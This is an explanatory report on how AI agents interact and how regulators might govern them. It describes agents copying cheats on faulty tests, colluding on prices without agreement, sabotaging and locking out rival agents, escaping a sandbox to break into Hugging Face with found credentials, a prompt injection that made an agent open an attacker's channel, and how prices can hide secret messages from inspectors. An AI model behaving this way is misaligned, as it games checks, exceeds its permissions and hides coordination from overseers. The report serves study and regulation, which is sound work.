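Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six others. He planted one agent that always cheated and labelled none of the work as accepted. The share of cheats rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest 2%. If a share *s* of agents cheats and the cheats are scattered at random, the chance that an agent with six neighbours sees at least one is

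1 − (1 − *s*)^6.

When 11% of agents cheat, about half the network would see an example of cheating. The share would probably be lower in practice, because cheats tend to cluster, but a minority can still influence much of a network this way.

Communication also helped contain the cheating. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share of agents in the networks that cheated reached 12% instead of 30%. In smaller teams with one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. But if the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

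The habit did not always last. When agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a separate experiment, among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore remove much of the influence.

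These results are closer to ordinary use than the Hugging Face incident, because Vaid used released models and did not ask them to hack anything. But every task had a faulty test, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on one model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so the spread of cheating is not inevitable. This does not prove that Claude models in general resist copying cheats, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied them far more often than GPT-5.5.

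### Pricing without an agreement

Agents that set prices can affect one another without sending messages. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing products over 300 rounds. They told the agents to maximise long-term profit and did not suggest cooperating. Each agent could see the other's past prices but had no other contact with it. Prices quickly rose above the competitive level, which is the price at which neither agent could earn more in a single round by changing its own price.

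The agents often mentioned the danger of a price war in their written reasoning. To test whether this affected their prices, Fish and colleagues reset the simulation and inserted reasoning in favor of avoiding a price war. The agents then chose substantially higher prices. Small changes in the instructions also affected prices. The main result held when the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2.

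Real competitors may use different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, simulated markets with four firms, using models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each firm had a cost of 1 per unit. The competitive price was 1.33, while a monopolist that owned all four firms would charge 2.05. Lee measured collusion as

(average profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

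A score of 0 means firms earn no more than they would under competition, and a score of 1 means they earn as much as a monopolist. High prices are hard to sustain because each firm can gain by undercutting the others. If three firms charge 2.05 and the fourth drops its price to 1.50, its profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08.

Markets in which all four firms used Claude scored 0.79, those with Gemini scored 0.72, and those with DeepSeek scored 0.24. In the GPT markets, agents set prices above even the monopoly level, which drove many buyers away, and the firms earned none of the extra profit. A regulator that looked only at profits could mistake these markets for competitive ones.

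Mixing the models did not reliably lower prices. Mixed markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude tended to be less collusive. Only the market with four different models was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. The model that led prices upwards earned less than those that followed.

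Lee used each company's cheapest model at its lowest reasoning setting, and a business might choose a better one. How the business sets up the agent also affects prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), the agents that kept prices high chose a new price every round after reading a full history of their rivals' prices. Agents that updated their pricing only every 25 rounds, from a summary of past results, moved towards competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) adds that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents care more about immediate profit than others.

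Agents can coordinate without a private channel, though having one makes the coordination more explicit. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), three to eight agents with the same costs sold goods. They had agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and they still matched one another's prices to the penny without one, by reading a public list. Competition law generally depends on finding an agreement, but these agents could match prices without making one.

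Telling agents not to collude may not prevent collusion. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which a written prohibition did not reduce collusion but an external enforcement mechanism did. All of these markets were simulated, with a few sellers and simple rules. The strongest evidence from a real market is still the study of German petrol stations, where margins rose when both stations in a local market had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

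### Shared conventions

Agents can also develop shared rules that nobody gave them. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired agents from groups of 24 to 200. Both agents in a pair chose a name from a list and earned a reward if their choices matched. Whole groups settled on a single name, even though each agent remembered only its own recent choices and results and did not know that it belonged to a larger group.

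Some groups favoured a particular name even when individual agents had shown no preference for it, so tests of single agents would not have revealed the bias. A large enough minority that always used a different name could switch the whole group to it. The game rewarded agents for agreeing, which made a convention more likely, and the choice of name did no harm.

Conventions also arose on the message board in the Hugging Face incident, without a game designed to produce them. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, but no other agent used it. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and others began to copy it the next day. Agents also adopted words for asking others to wait or for vetoing a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began to publish digital keys so that others could verify their messages, but at least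 one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

Agents can behave alike without communicating. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. They ran on the same model and had the same instructions. An investigator who saw such a match in a real system could easily mistake it for coordination.

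### When communication helped

A lack of communication can cause harm too. Anthropic asked agents to manage jobs on a computer system with limited capacity but gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with requests. In one run, they submitted 2.4 million, and the system accepted 117. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum where agents can agree on rules might prevent this, although that would depend on the agents' instructions and how readily the model cooperates.

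Communication also helped agents search for security flaws in 15 open-source programs. A group of 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents with a shared forum found 266 flaws while processing 27 million tokens, whereas agents working separately found 21 with 6.5 million. The group had an advantage because it could search anywhere in the code, while the separate agents had to stay within certain parts. In those parts, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. But only 12 flaws were found by both, so the two methods together found more than either did alone.

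Agents with conflicting instructions sometimes used communication to settle their conflict. Anthropic gave three agents access to the same program and told each to rewrite it in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They soon began to sabotage each other's work, and some locked their rivals out. In 98% of runs with Claude Mythos 5, the agents eventually agreed to a truce, and in many of those runs they cleaned up the damage and asked a person to decide. In most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or did not end. The experiment made the agents share a computer for four hours with incompatible instructions, a situation a deployer could avoid by checking the instructions first.

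Agents that can talk to one another do not always share the facts that matter. Anthropic divided the facts about a decision, such as whom to hire, among four agents, so that the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong choice. After discussion, groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

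## Can regulators set rules for how agents identify themselves and communicate?

Agents can use communication to spread attacks and ways to cheat, but also to warn one another and settle conflicts. To keep the benefits, a regulator could leave communication legal and set rules for what an agent must reveal about itself, which channels it may use, and what records the parties must keep. Much of the technology for this exists in some form, but almost all of it is optional, and it covers agents run by identifiable companies far better than agents that people run themselves.

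### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, examined three measures that would help governments find out who is using agents, where, and for what. They did not ask governments to impose the measures immediately, because they thought the drawbacks, especially for privacy, needed more study.

An agent identifier is a record that links a running agent to its developer, its deployer or its principal. The simplest kind shows only that an AI agent is involved. A more specific one identifies a single running copy, which is useful because two copies of the same agent can have different users, tools and instructions. A scheme's designers must also decide which actions carry the identifier and who can read it. For example, a bank might see the identifier on a payment while the shop does not. The identifier can link to an "agent card" that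 lists test results for the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies responsible for it.

Real-time monitoring checks an agent's actions automatically as they happen, and it does not require anyone to store the data. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap, because it has to produce a result immediately. A monitor that covers many agents can also look for patterns, and Chan and colleagues suggest correlated price movements as a possible sign of collusion. Such movements do not prove collusion, because hotels also raise prices together when a city hosts a cup final.

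Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs so that investigators can reconstruct events. They matter most for harm that appears slowly. If many companies used agents to hire staff, a bias might become visible only when someone compared hiring across all of them. But some business customers buy AI services on the condition that the provider keeps no logs. Google's version of this option, as Chan and colleagues described it in 2024, kept logs for 72 hours, so an investigator who arrived a week after an incident would find none.

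A year later, in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared training an agent to behave well to training a driver, and such measures to the traffic lights and speed cameras that roads need whoever is driving. They added identity binding, which links an agent to a legally recognised person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner without displaying the owner's name. They also proposed certificates for claims about an agent, such as which tools it can use, and ways to reverse an agent's actions.

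### One booking, step by step

Suppose a booking platform requires identifiers, proof of authority and logs when the traveller's agent arranges the trip to Lisbon.

**Identification.** The travel company's harness attaches a digitally signed identifier to the agent's first message. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone can verify it. The hotel's software checks the signature, and the hotel's agent sends its own signed identifier in return. The harness should do the signing, because a model could leave out the identifier or copy another agent's. A regulator could later establish which companies' agents dealt with each other, but not whether either agent had permission to make a deal.

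**Authority.** The traveller has signed a permission to spend up to 500 euros on one flight and three nights in Lisbon, valid until Friday. The traveller's agent should not show the hotel the whole document, because a hotel agent that also knew the flight cost 190 euros could work out that 310 remained and would have little reason to accept 300. Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has sufficient funds without revealing the balance. The hotel would learn only that the agent may agree to this price. A regulator with a legal right to see the full permission could check that the deal fell within it.

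The main agent gives its flight helper a narrower permission than the one it received from the traveller: one flight, at most 200 euros, until six o'clock today. The helper presents both permissions to the airline, whose software verifies the signatures and checks that the helper's limits fall within the traveller's. A regulator could then trace the ticket back through the helper and the main agent to the traveller. The access tokens that websites commonly use do not allow this because, as Chan and colleagues point out, a token for one service cannot link an agent's activity across services or link a helper to the agent that started it.

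Several helpers with valid permissions could still overspend together. The records would reveal this afterwards, but only a shared balance would prevent it.

**Logging.** When the agents agree on 300 euros, each side records the price, dates and cancellation terms, and signs its entry. To make later changes detectable, the software can give every entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before:

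fingerprint of entry *n* = *H*(entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1).

*H* is a function whose output changes unpredictably if any part of the input changes. If the travel company later altered the price, that fingerprint and every later one would change and no longer match the hotel's copy. The regulator could detect the change by comparing the copies. But as Reid and colleagues explain, a signature commits a company to its record without proving that the event took place. Two companies working together could sign the same false entry.

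### How much of the infrastructure exists?

The two best-known protocols for agents are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP gives agents a standard way to find and use tools and data. A2A, which Google introduced, carries messages between agents over ordinary web connections. MCP relies on an existing standard, OAuth, to grant access, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

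The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on the missing parts. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that several groups discussed agents at the IETF's latest meeting, in San Francisco. One difficulty was that OAuth has not always distinguished a piece of software from a running copy of it. If the travel company ran 1,000 agents under one OAuth identifier, a hotel could identify the company but not the individual agent.

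In the United States, NIST runs the AI Agent Standards Initiative. It publishes standards and guidance but does not regulate AI companies. Booth and colleagues propose a project to show how existing identity standards can work for agents inside an organisation, ending in a practice guide. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, so the first phase would not help a hotel when an unknown agent contacts it. A later NIST blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), lists design principles for such systems.

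| Part | What it does | Who has to use it |
|---|---|---|
| MCP | Connects agents to tools and data | Nobody by default; a tool's provider can insist on it |
| A2A | Carries messages between agents | Nobody by default; a platform can insist on it |
| IETF work on agent identity | Would identify running software and trace delegation | Nobody; adoption is voluntary |
| Web Bot Auth | Marks a web request as coming from an identified agent | Nobody by default; a website can refuse unmarked agents |
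| NIST guidance | Shows organisations how to apply identity standards | Nobody; it is advice |
| Mastercard's Agent Pay | Lets the merchant and the banks see that an agent made a purchase | Businesses and cardholders that choose the service |

Of these, Agent Pay is the closest to a working identifier for the Lisbon booking. Reid and colleagues report that it has operated in Australia since January 2026. A payment company can make identification a condition of its service, so an agent that needs to pay has a reason to comply.

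Registration schemes are less developed. Vahtras (2026) argues for a registration framework in *Before we power businesses with AI agents*. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, called for digital IDs for agents but said the government had no unified system for identifying them across its own agencies. Private bodies are also trying to fill the gap, including GLEIF, which oversees identification codes for companies, and FIDO, an industry alliance that sets login standards, according to McConvey's *Agents are going rogue, and it’s up to the identity sector* (2026).

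Reid and colleagues found that no widely trusted body issues identities to agents in general. Identities are also hard to withdraw, because the issuer may not know everyone who might check them. Current decentralised systems therefore make credentials expire quickly. If a credential lasted an hour, a thief could use it for at most an hour, but an agent that negotiated for two weeks would need 336 of them.

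A regulator could make parts of this compulsory without registering every agent. Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, such as laboratories that handle pathogens, or only from businesses above a certain size. Courts could also consider compliance when deciding who is liable for harm. The EU AI Act already requires companies to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, and an identifier could help them do so.

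### Tracing an agent that shows no identifier

Some agents can be traced without registration. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that the evidence is split between the victim and the company that hosts the model. The victim sees what the agent did but not whose it is. The company has logs tied to customers' accounts but cannot tell which session caused the harm.

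Their solution is to put a distinctive code in text the agent will read. Suppose an unidentified agent keeps reserving and cancelling rooms at a hotel. An authorised investigator places a reference code, such as RMA-7T4Q19, in the hotel's next reply. The agent passes the reply to its model, so the code appears in the logs of the company hosting the model. The investigator sends the company the code and a narrow time window, and the company searches its logs to find the account.

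False matches are unlikely. A random six-character code drawn from 26 letters and ten digits has about 2.2 billion possible values. Even if ten million other requests in the time window each contained such a code, the expected number of accidental matches would be about 0.005. In Chocron and colleagues' experiments, detection was almost perfect when the agent's operator did not try to avoid it.

An operator who wanted to hide could use a program that rewrites all incoming text and removes the code. To counter this, Chocron and colleagues hide the signal in facts the agent needs. The hotel might, for example, offer an unusual combination of room, view and breakfast, which the program could not remove without spoiling the booking.

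The method has three requirements that a regulator could not assume would be met. The investigator must be able to reach the agent while it is active, the hosting company must keep logs and cooperate, and the agent must use a hosted model. The method could therefore miss customers with no-logging agreements and anyone who runs a model on their own computer. A regulator could address the logging problem by requiring companies to keep records for a minimum period, though this would somewhat reduce privacy.

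### Requiring approved channels

A regulator might require agents to communicate only through channels that someone monitors. Chan and colleagues propose that online services have separate "agent channels", for example through a dedicated block of internet addresses. If malicious instructions began to spread from agent to agent, a hotel could close its agent channel while people kept booking through its website. Services could attract agents to the channel by making it faster and simpler to use than the website. Chan and colleagues think this incentive may not last, because agents are getting better at using ordinary websites.

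To verify compliance, an inspector could read the list of addresses that an agent's harness permits, then order the agent to contact an address that is not on the list. A blocked attempt is good evidence that the direct route is closed, but agents might still communicate indirectly through approved services. OpenAI's agents, for example, built their message board inside a software installation service they were allowed to use. To rule out indirect routes, an inspector would have to check every place where one agent can write something that another can read.

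Outsiders can also get an agent to communicate outside the approved channel. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by Zenity Labs, a security company, in which hidden instructions made an OpenClaw agent create a new chat connection and accept Telegram messages from a bot that the attacker controlled. A harness that stopped the agent from adding connections would have prevented this, but it would also make the agent less useful to people who want it to connect to new services.

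Approved channels can carry hidden messages too. Suppose two hotels' agents may exchange nothing except room prices, and each can choose the cents freely. Every price then has 100 possible endings and can carry

log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits

of hidden information. Twenty prices could carry about 133 bits, enough for a 128-bit encryption key. The platform could require whole euros, but an agent that could plausibly charge any of eight prices would still have three bits per message. A rule on channels can therefore make secret coordination slower and easier to detect, but no inspection could show that none is taking place.

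### Requiring messages that people can read

Reid and colleagues expect agents' private abbreviations to drift furthest from ordinary language where no organisation is responsible for keeping messages readable. The reasoning a model writes for itself can drift in the same way. They cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which reports that the model tended to produce unreadable reasoning after training for performance.

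Requiring all messages to be in plain English would be too strict. Computers exchange most bookings as structured data, and a form with fields for dates and price is less ambiguous than a paragraph. Chan and colleagues describe a protocol that lets agents agree on a data format in ordinary language and then switch to it. A more practical rule would require that anyone with the published specification can decode every message. An inspector could test this by giving a random sample of messages to someone who did not build the system.

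The specification would have to define words as well as fields. Reid and colleagues warn that two companies' agents may use "deadline" or "authorised" to mean different things. A person could therefore read every message and still misunderstand what the agents had agreed.

Even a readable message may carry information that a human reader would miss. One possible test is to run the same negotiation in a sandbox with and without a separate program rewording each message. If the agents consistently reached different results, the original wording probably carried such information. Each version would need several runs, because agents vary from one run to the next and the rewording may introduce mistakes. The test could find some violations, but passing it would not prove compliance, because it would miss signals in prices or timing.

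### Privacy and the power of registries

Identifiers could expose private information about the people who use agents. Flanagan compares visiting several airline websites with asking an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the person to a job interview without their employer finding out. The request reveals far more about the person than the visits do. If every service saw the same identifier, companies could combine what they knew and reconstruct much of a person's life. Chan and colleagues add that governments could abuse such records for surveillance.

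Flanagan replies that a service often needs to know only that an agent has authority, not who gave it. An intermediary could hold the traveller's identity and release it only under set conditions, much as internet providers can share customers' details in a criminal investigation. The agent could also show each hotel a different identifier. This would prevent hotels from combining their records on the traveller, but also from discovering that one agent had reserved rooms at ten of them. Only the intermediary could link the bookings to each other and to the traveller, which would make its records valuable to thieves and governments.

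Such an intermediary would also have power over who can use agents. If banks and airlines accepted agents only from certified companies, travellers would have to use those companies even if the companies logged too much or did not support the travellers' language. Chan and colleagues suggest a remedy modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites free security certificates and helped to make encrypted connections standard. A similar issuer for agents would make it harder for a few companies to control access.

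Free certificates work for websites because the issuer checks only that the applicant controls the web address. Judging whether an agent is safe takes much more work, and a certifier may not do it. TrustARC, then called TRUSTe, often certified websites' privacy policies without checking them. Chan and colleagues cite a study by Edelman that found certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A regulator that relied on private certifiers would have to inspect them.

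### Agents that never register

A traveller can download an open model, combine it with OpenClaw and run the agent at home. No company would issue the agent an identifier, and someone who planned to misuse it would be unlikely to apply for one. A scheme that covered only law-abiding companies would therefore miss many of the agents that regulators most want to find.

Chan and colleagues answer that an unregistered agent still needs services from others. Banks and airlines could refuse it, and companies that rent out computing power could ask large-scale operators of agents to show that they use identifiers and logs. Businesses and other agents could report incidents involving agents that nobody else monitors. These measures work best for financial transactions and tasks that need a lot of computing power, and are weakest against a single agent that only reads and posts messages.

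The agent could also pretend to be a person. A hotel that required identifiers on its agent channel would still have a website for human guests, and capable agents increasingly get past the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. The hotel could demand proof that every visitor is human, but that would inconvenience all its guests to catch a few agents. It makes more sense to ask for such proof only before risky actions, as banks already do when they verify new customers.

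Registering agents without registering their principals would achieve little. Researchers found only about 17,000 people behind the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, or roughly one for every 88 agents. A hotel owner with 88 registered agents could use them all to praise the hotel on a booking platform. Each agent would have a valid identifier, and the fraud would be visible only if the registry showed that they had the same owner.

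### Knowing who an agent is and what it will do

Even a perfect identifier does not predict how an agent will behave. The attack on Hugging Face came from OpenAI, a well-known company that could easily have registered its agents. If its network had attached an identifier to all outgoing traffic, the agents could still have used the credentials they found.

The identifier would have helped Hugging Face respond to the attack. Chocron and colleagues note that the attack traffic gave Hugging Face no standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. OpenAI took nine days to recognize its connection to the attack on its own, and a phone call from Hugging Face on the first day might have saved most of that time.

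Certificates can narrow the gap by adding facts about an agent. But tests cannot prove that an agent will never break a safety rule, so Chan and colleagues warn that a certificate of good behaviour could create false confidence. A regulator would do better to certify an agent's tools, permissions and spending limits, which an inspector can check again after an incident.

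## What can regulators already require, and who is responsible for harm?

An identifier can lead an investigator to the company behind an agent, but the law determines what that company had to do beforehand and whether it must pay for the harm. Lawmakers wrote most of the relevant laws before agents were on sale. Some regulators think these laws still work, because a company's duties are the same whether it acts through an employee or an agent. Critics reply that companies using agents may lack the knowledge and control needed to meet those duties.

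### The case for relying on existing law

Britain has no general law on AI, so its regulators apply the laws they already enforce. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer and competition law, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates financial services, and Ofcom regulates online safety. The DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), which the four regulators published on 30 October, sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for individual consumers.

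The DRCF paper of March 2026 makes clear that no British regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson making the same point in October: "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

The argument for holding a company responsible for its agent's actions is that the company chose to use the agent and benefits from its work. If autonomy reduced responsibility, a company could escape its duties by automating the decisions most likely to harm people. The Dutch tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate when its automated scoring system marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) report in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the Dutch data protection regulator rejected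 this defence because an organisation that uses such a system is responsible for its output.

Responsibility is fairly simple to assign in principle under data protection law, which places the duties on whoever decides why and how to process personal data. Choosing to use an agent is part of deciding how. If the travel company's agent sent the traveller's passport number to ten hotels when only one needed it, the company could not avoid responsibility by blaming the agent.

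Existing consumer law also applies to agents. The CMA (2026) expects suppliers to explain an agent's risks and limitations, present accurately how it works, and avoid terms that surprise customers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. For example, a travel company could not advertise an agent that "never overspends" if its harness had no spending cap.

The CMA also expects suppliers to make it easy for consumers to control what an agent can access and how much autonomy it has. This comes close to a limit on autonomy, but the user chooses the level. A traveller could still let the agent make every payment without asking.

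### How British regulators have used their powers

Meta launched a personal agent called Muse in Britain on 24 November 2026. The CMA had several weeks' notice, and Meta changed its terms and conditions after discussing them with the CMA. According to the ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The regulators therefore obtained changes without a new law, before any customer in Britain had used the product.

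They depended on Meta's cooperation to do so. Consumer and data protection law do not generally require a company to get a regulator's approval before launching an agent. The DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about personal agents on 16 November, complaining that engagement "has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators" (quoted in Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*).

A company that ignores the regulators risks a fine. The CMA can now decide for itself that a business has broken consumer law and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. *Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that between April and mid-October the CMA opened six investigations, imposed fines of over £11.8 million and ordered more than £2.3 million in redress. The businesses under investigation include airlines, a car park operator and a driving school.

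Financial regulation is stricter because a firm generally needs authorisation before it offers a regulated service. The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) explains that technology companies could come under financial regulation if their agents arrange borrowing, facilitate payments or make investment decisions for consumers. If the travel company's agent began arranging loans for holidays, the company might need authorisation first. In effect, the law would forbid any agent to arrange such loans unless its deployer was authorised.

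The ICO is still gathering evidence. It asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute how they test and deploy agents, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒's *AI代理自主性惹議 英國監管機構要求十大開發商強化數據保護* (2026). The enquiries followed reports that agents had evaded safeguards, used unauthorised channels and entered outside systems such as Hugging Face's. The ICO also invited organisations to explain, by 20 November, how they manage the risks (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*).

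Existing law has most trouble with harm that arises when agents deal with one another. The CMA published guidance on agents on 9 March 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), but that guidance concerns consumer law. If several hotels' agents learned to keep prices high and each hotel displayed its price clearly, the hotels would probably not have misled anyone. Competition law would generally require evidence of an agreement, but the DRCF warns that agents may learn to coordinate whether or not their developers and deployers intended it.

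MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) summarises an April post by the DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, which warned that agents blur liability, consent and user control. The law firm Wiggin quotes the DRCF's view that interactions between agents and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility". Regulators can therefore be unable to prove which company is responsible, even when they are certain that one of them is.

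### Which parts of the EU AI Act apply to an agent?

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its high-risk rules would not cover the agent that books a hotel in Lisbon, but the developer of the general-purpose model inside the agent still has duties under a different set of rules.

Every developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model and give information to companies that build on it. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it against misuse and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, the same figure that would trigger the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill.

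The deployer of a high-risk system must also follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, check the quality of input data, monitor the system, keep logs, and suspend use if it has reason to think there is a risk. Reed and colleagues regard the duty to suspend use as absolute, whereas most of the other duties require only suitable care. Like Article 14, these duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

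Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models by evaluating the models, restricting their access to the market and fining their developers, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

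The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed break-ins by agents they were testing, and by mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked them how they contain and test their models.

Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests, as The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a company puts a model or system on the market or into service. The exclusion is sensible because regulators want developers to discover dangerous behaviour before release, and the risk of a fine for every failed experiment might discourage testing.

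The exclusion does not, however, cover "testing in real world conditions". The Commission could argue that a test which reaches Hugging Face's servers fits that description. But the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its agents in a sandbox. The lawyers therefore have a reasonable argument about the unreleased research model that ran most of the attacking agents. Their argument is weaker for the agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, because that model was already on the market.

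Even if the exclusion did not apply, the Commission would have to identify a duty the company had broken, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. If the exclusion covered all such tests, the Act would offer little protection during testing, when developers may switch off safeguards that their customers' agents have.

### Disclosure laws in the United States and controls in China

American state laws in this field apply to the companies that develop the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). These developers must also publish a safety framework, and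 must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

None of the three laws sets a maximum level of autonomy, but they can make a limit binding if a developer adopts one. California requires a developer to comply with the framework it publishes, so a promise there never to run agents on dangerous tasks without live monitoring would become a legal duty. However, a developer can usually avoid that duty by writing a vaguer framework. The travel company and the hotel would have no duties under any of these laws because they do not develop frontier models.

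Fast reporting also depends on fast detection. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the attack on Hugging Face and announced the connection a day later. If New York's 72-hour reporting deadline ran from when a company discovered an incident, OpenAI would have met it with two days to spare, and Hugging Face would not have learned anything sooner.

The draft AI AGENT Act, a federal proposal, would regulate consumer agents more directly. It would require an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to act in a "fiduciary-like manner", which means putting the user's interests first, according to a summary from the Office of Senator Warner (2026). The travel agent could not favour a hotel for paying a higher commission, but it could still make the booking without asking the user.

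China already requires some checks before release. Under its Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve agents (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, October 2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access through a website or app. The export controls would therefore not limit what a Chinese company's agent did for travellers in Lisbon who used it through an app.

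| Law | Who must comply | Main requirements | Effect on autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| British consumer law | Businesses that supply or use agents | Clear information, fair terms, easy control for users | Users must be able to limit it |
| British financial regulation | Firms that offer regulated services | Authorisation before offering the service | Forbids these services to agents of unauthorised firms |
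| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | Safety checks, human oversight, logs, suspension if risks appear | Oversight must suit the level of autonomy |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model developers | Documentation; evaluation, safeguards and incident reports if the model poses systemic risk | No fixed limit, but the Commission can restrict a model's market access |
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Published framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | Only limits that developers set themselves |
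| New York RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Sets no maximum |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to New York's, and independent audits from 2028 | Sets no maximum |

### Do companies know enough to be responsible?

Reed and colleagues at Queen Mary University of London studied British and EU rules for online platforms, personal data and financial services, as well as the AI Act. They found that regulation assumes the responsible company can foresee a risk and do something about it. Agents make both less certain, because the user chooses the goal but the agent chooses the means, adapts them as it learns more and may recruit other agents.

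Knowledge of an agent's weaknesses and control over its use also tend to be in different organisations. Suppose a hotel buys a booking agent from a software firm, which built it on a developer's model. The developer knows that the model tends to give in to persistent customers, but doesn't know that anyone will use it to negotiate prices. The software firm knows the agent will negotiate, but is unaware of this weakness. The hotel lets the agent offer discounts and later finds that the agent has sold a month's rooms at half price.

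The hotel may have had no way to learn about the weakness in advance. Reed and colleagues point out that suppliers keep information about risks confidential, and that a supplier may not know it has created one. Some risks appear only when several suppliers' choices interact, even though each choice is reasonable by itself. Even so, current rules place most of the responsibility on the business that uses the agent.

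One objection is that employers have always been responsible for staff they cannot fully predict. Reed and colleagues answer that an agent is harder to predict than an employee because it does not reason as a person does, and its explanation of a decision may have nothing to do with the real cause. That is true, but it could be a reason to use agents more cautiously rather than a reason to reduce responsibility for what they do. For example, a hotel that cannot predict how an agent will negotiate could give it a fixed price list.

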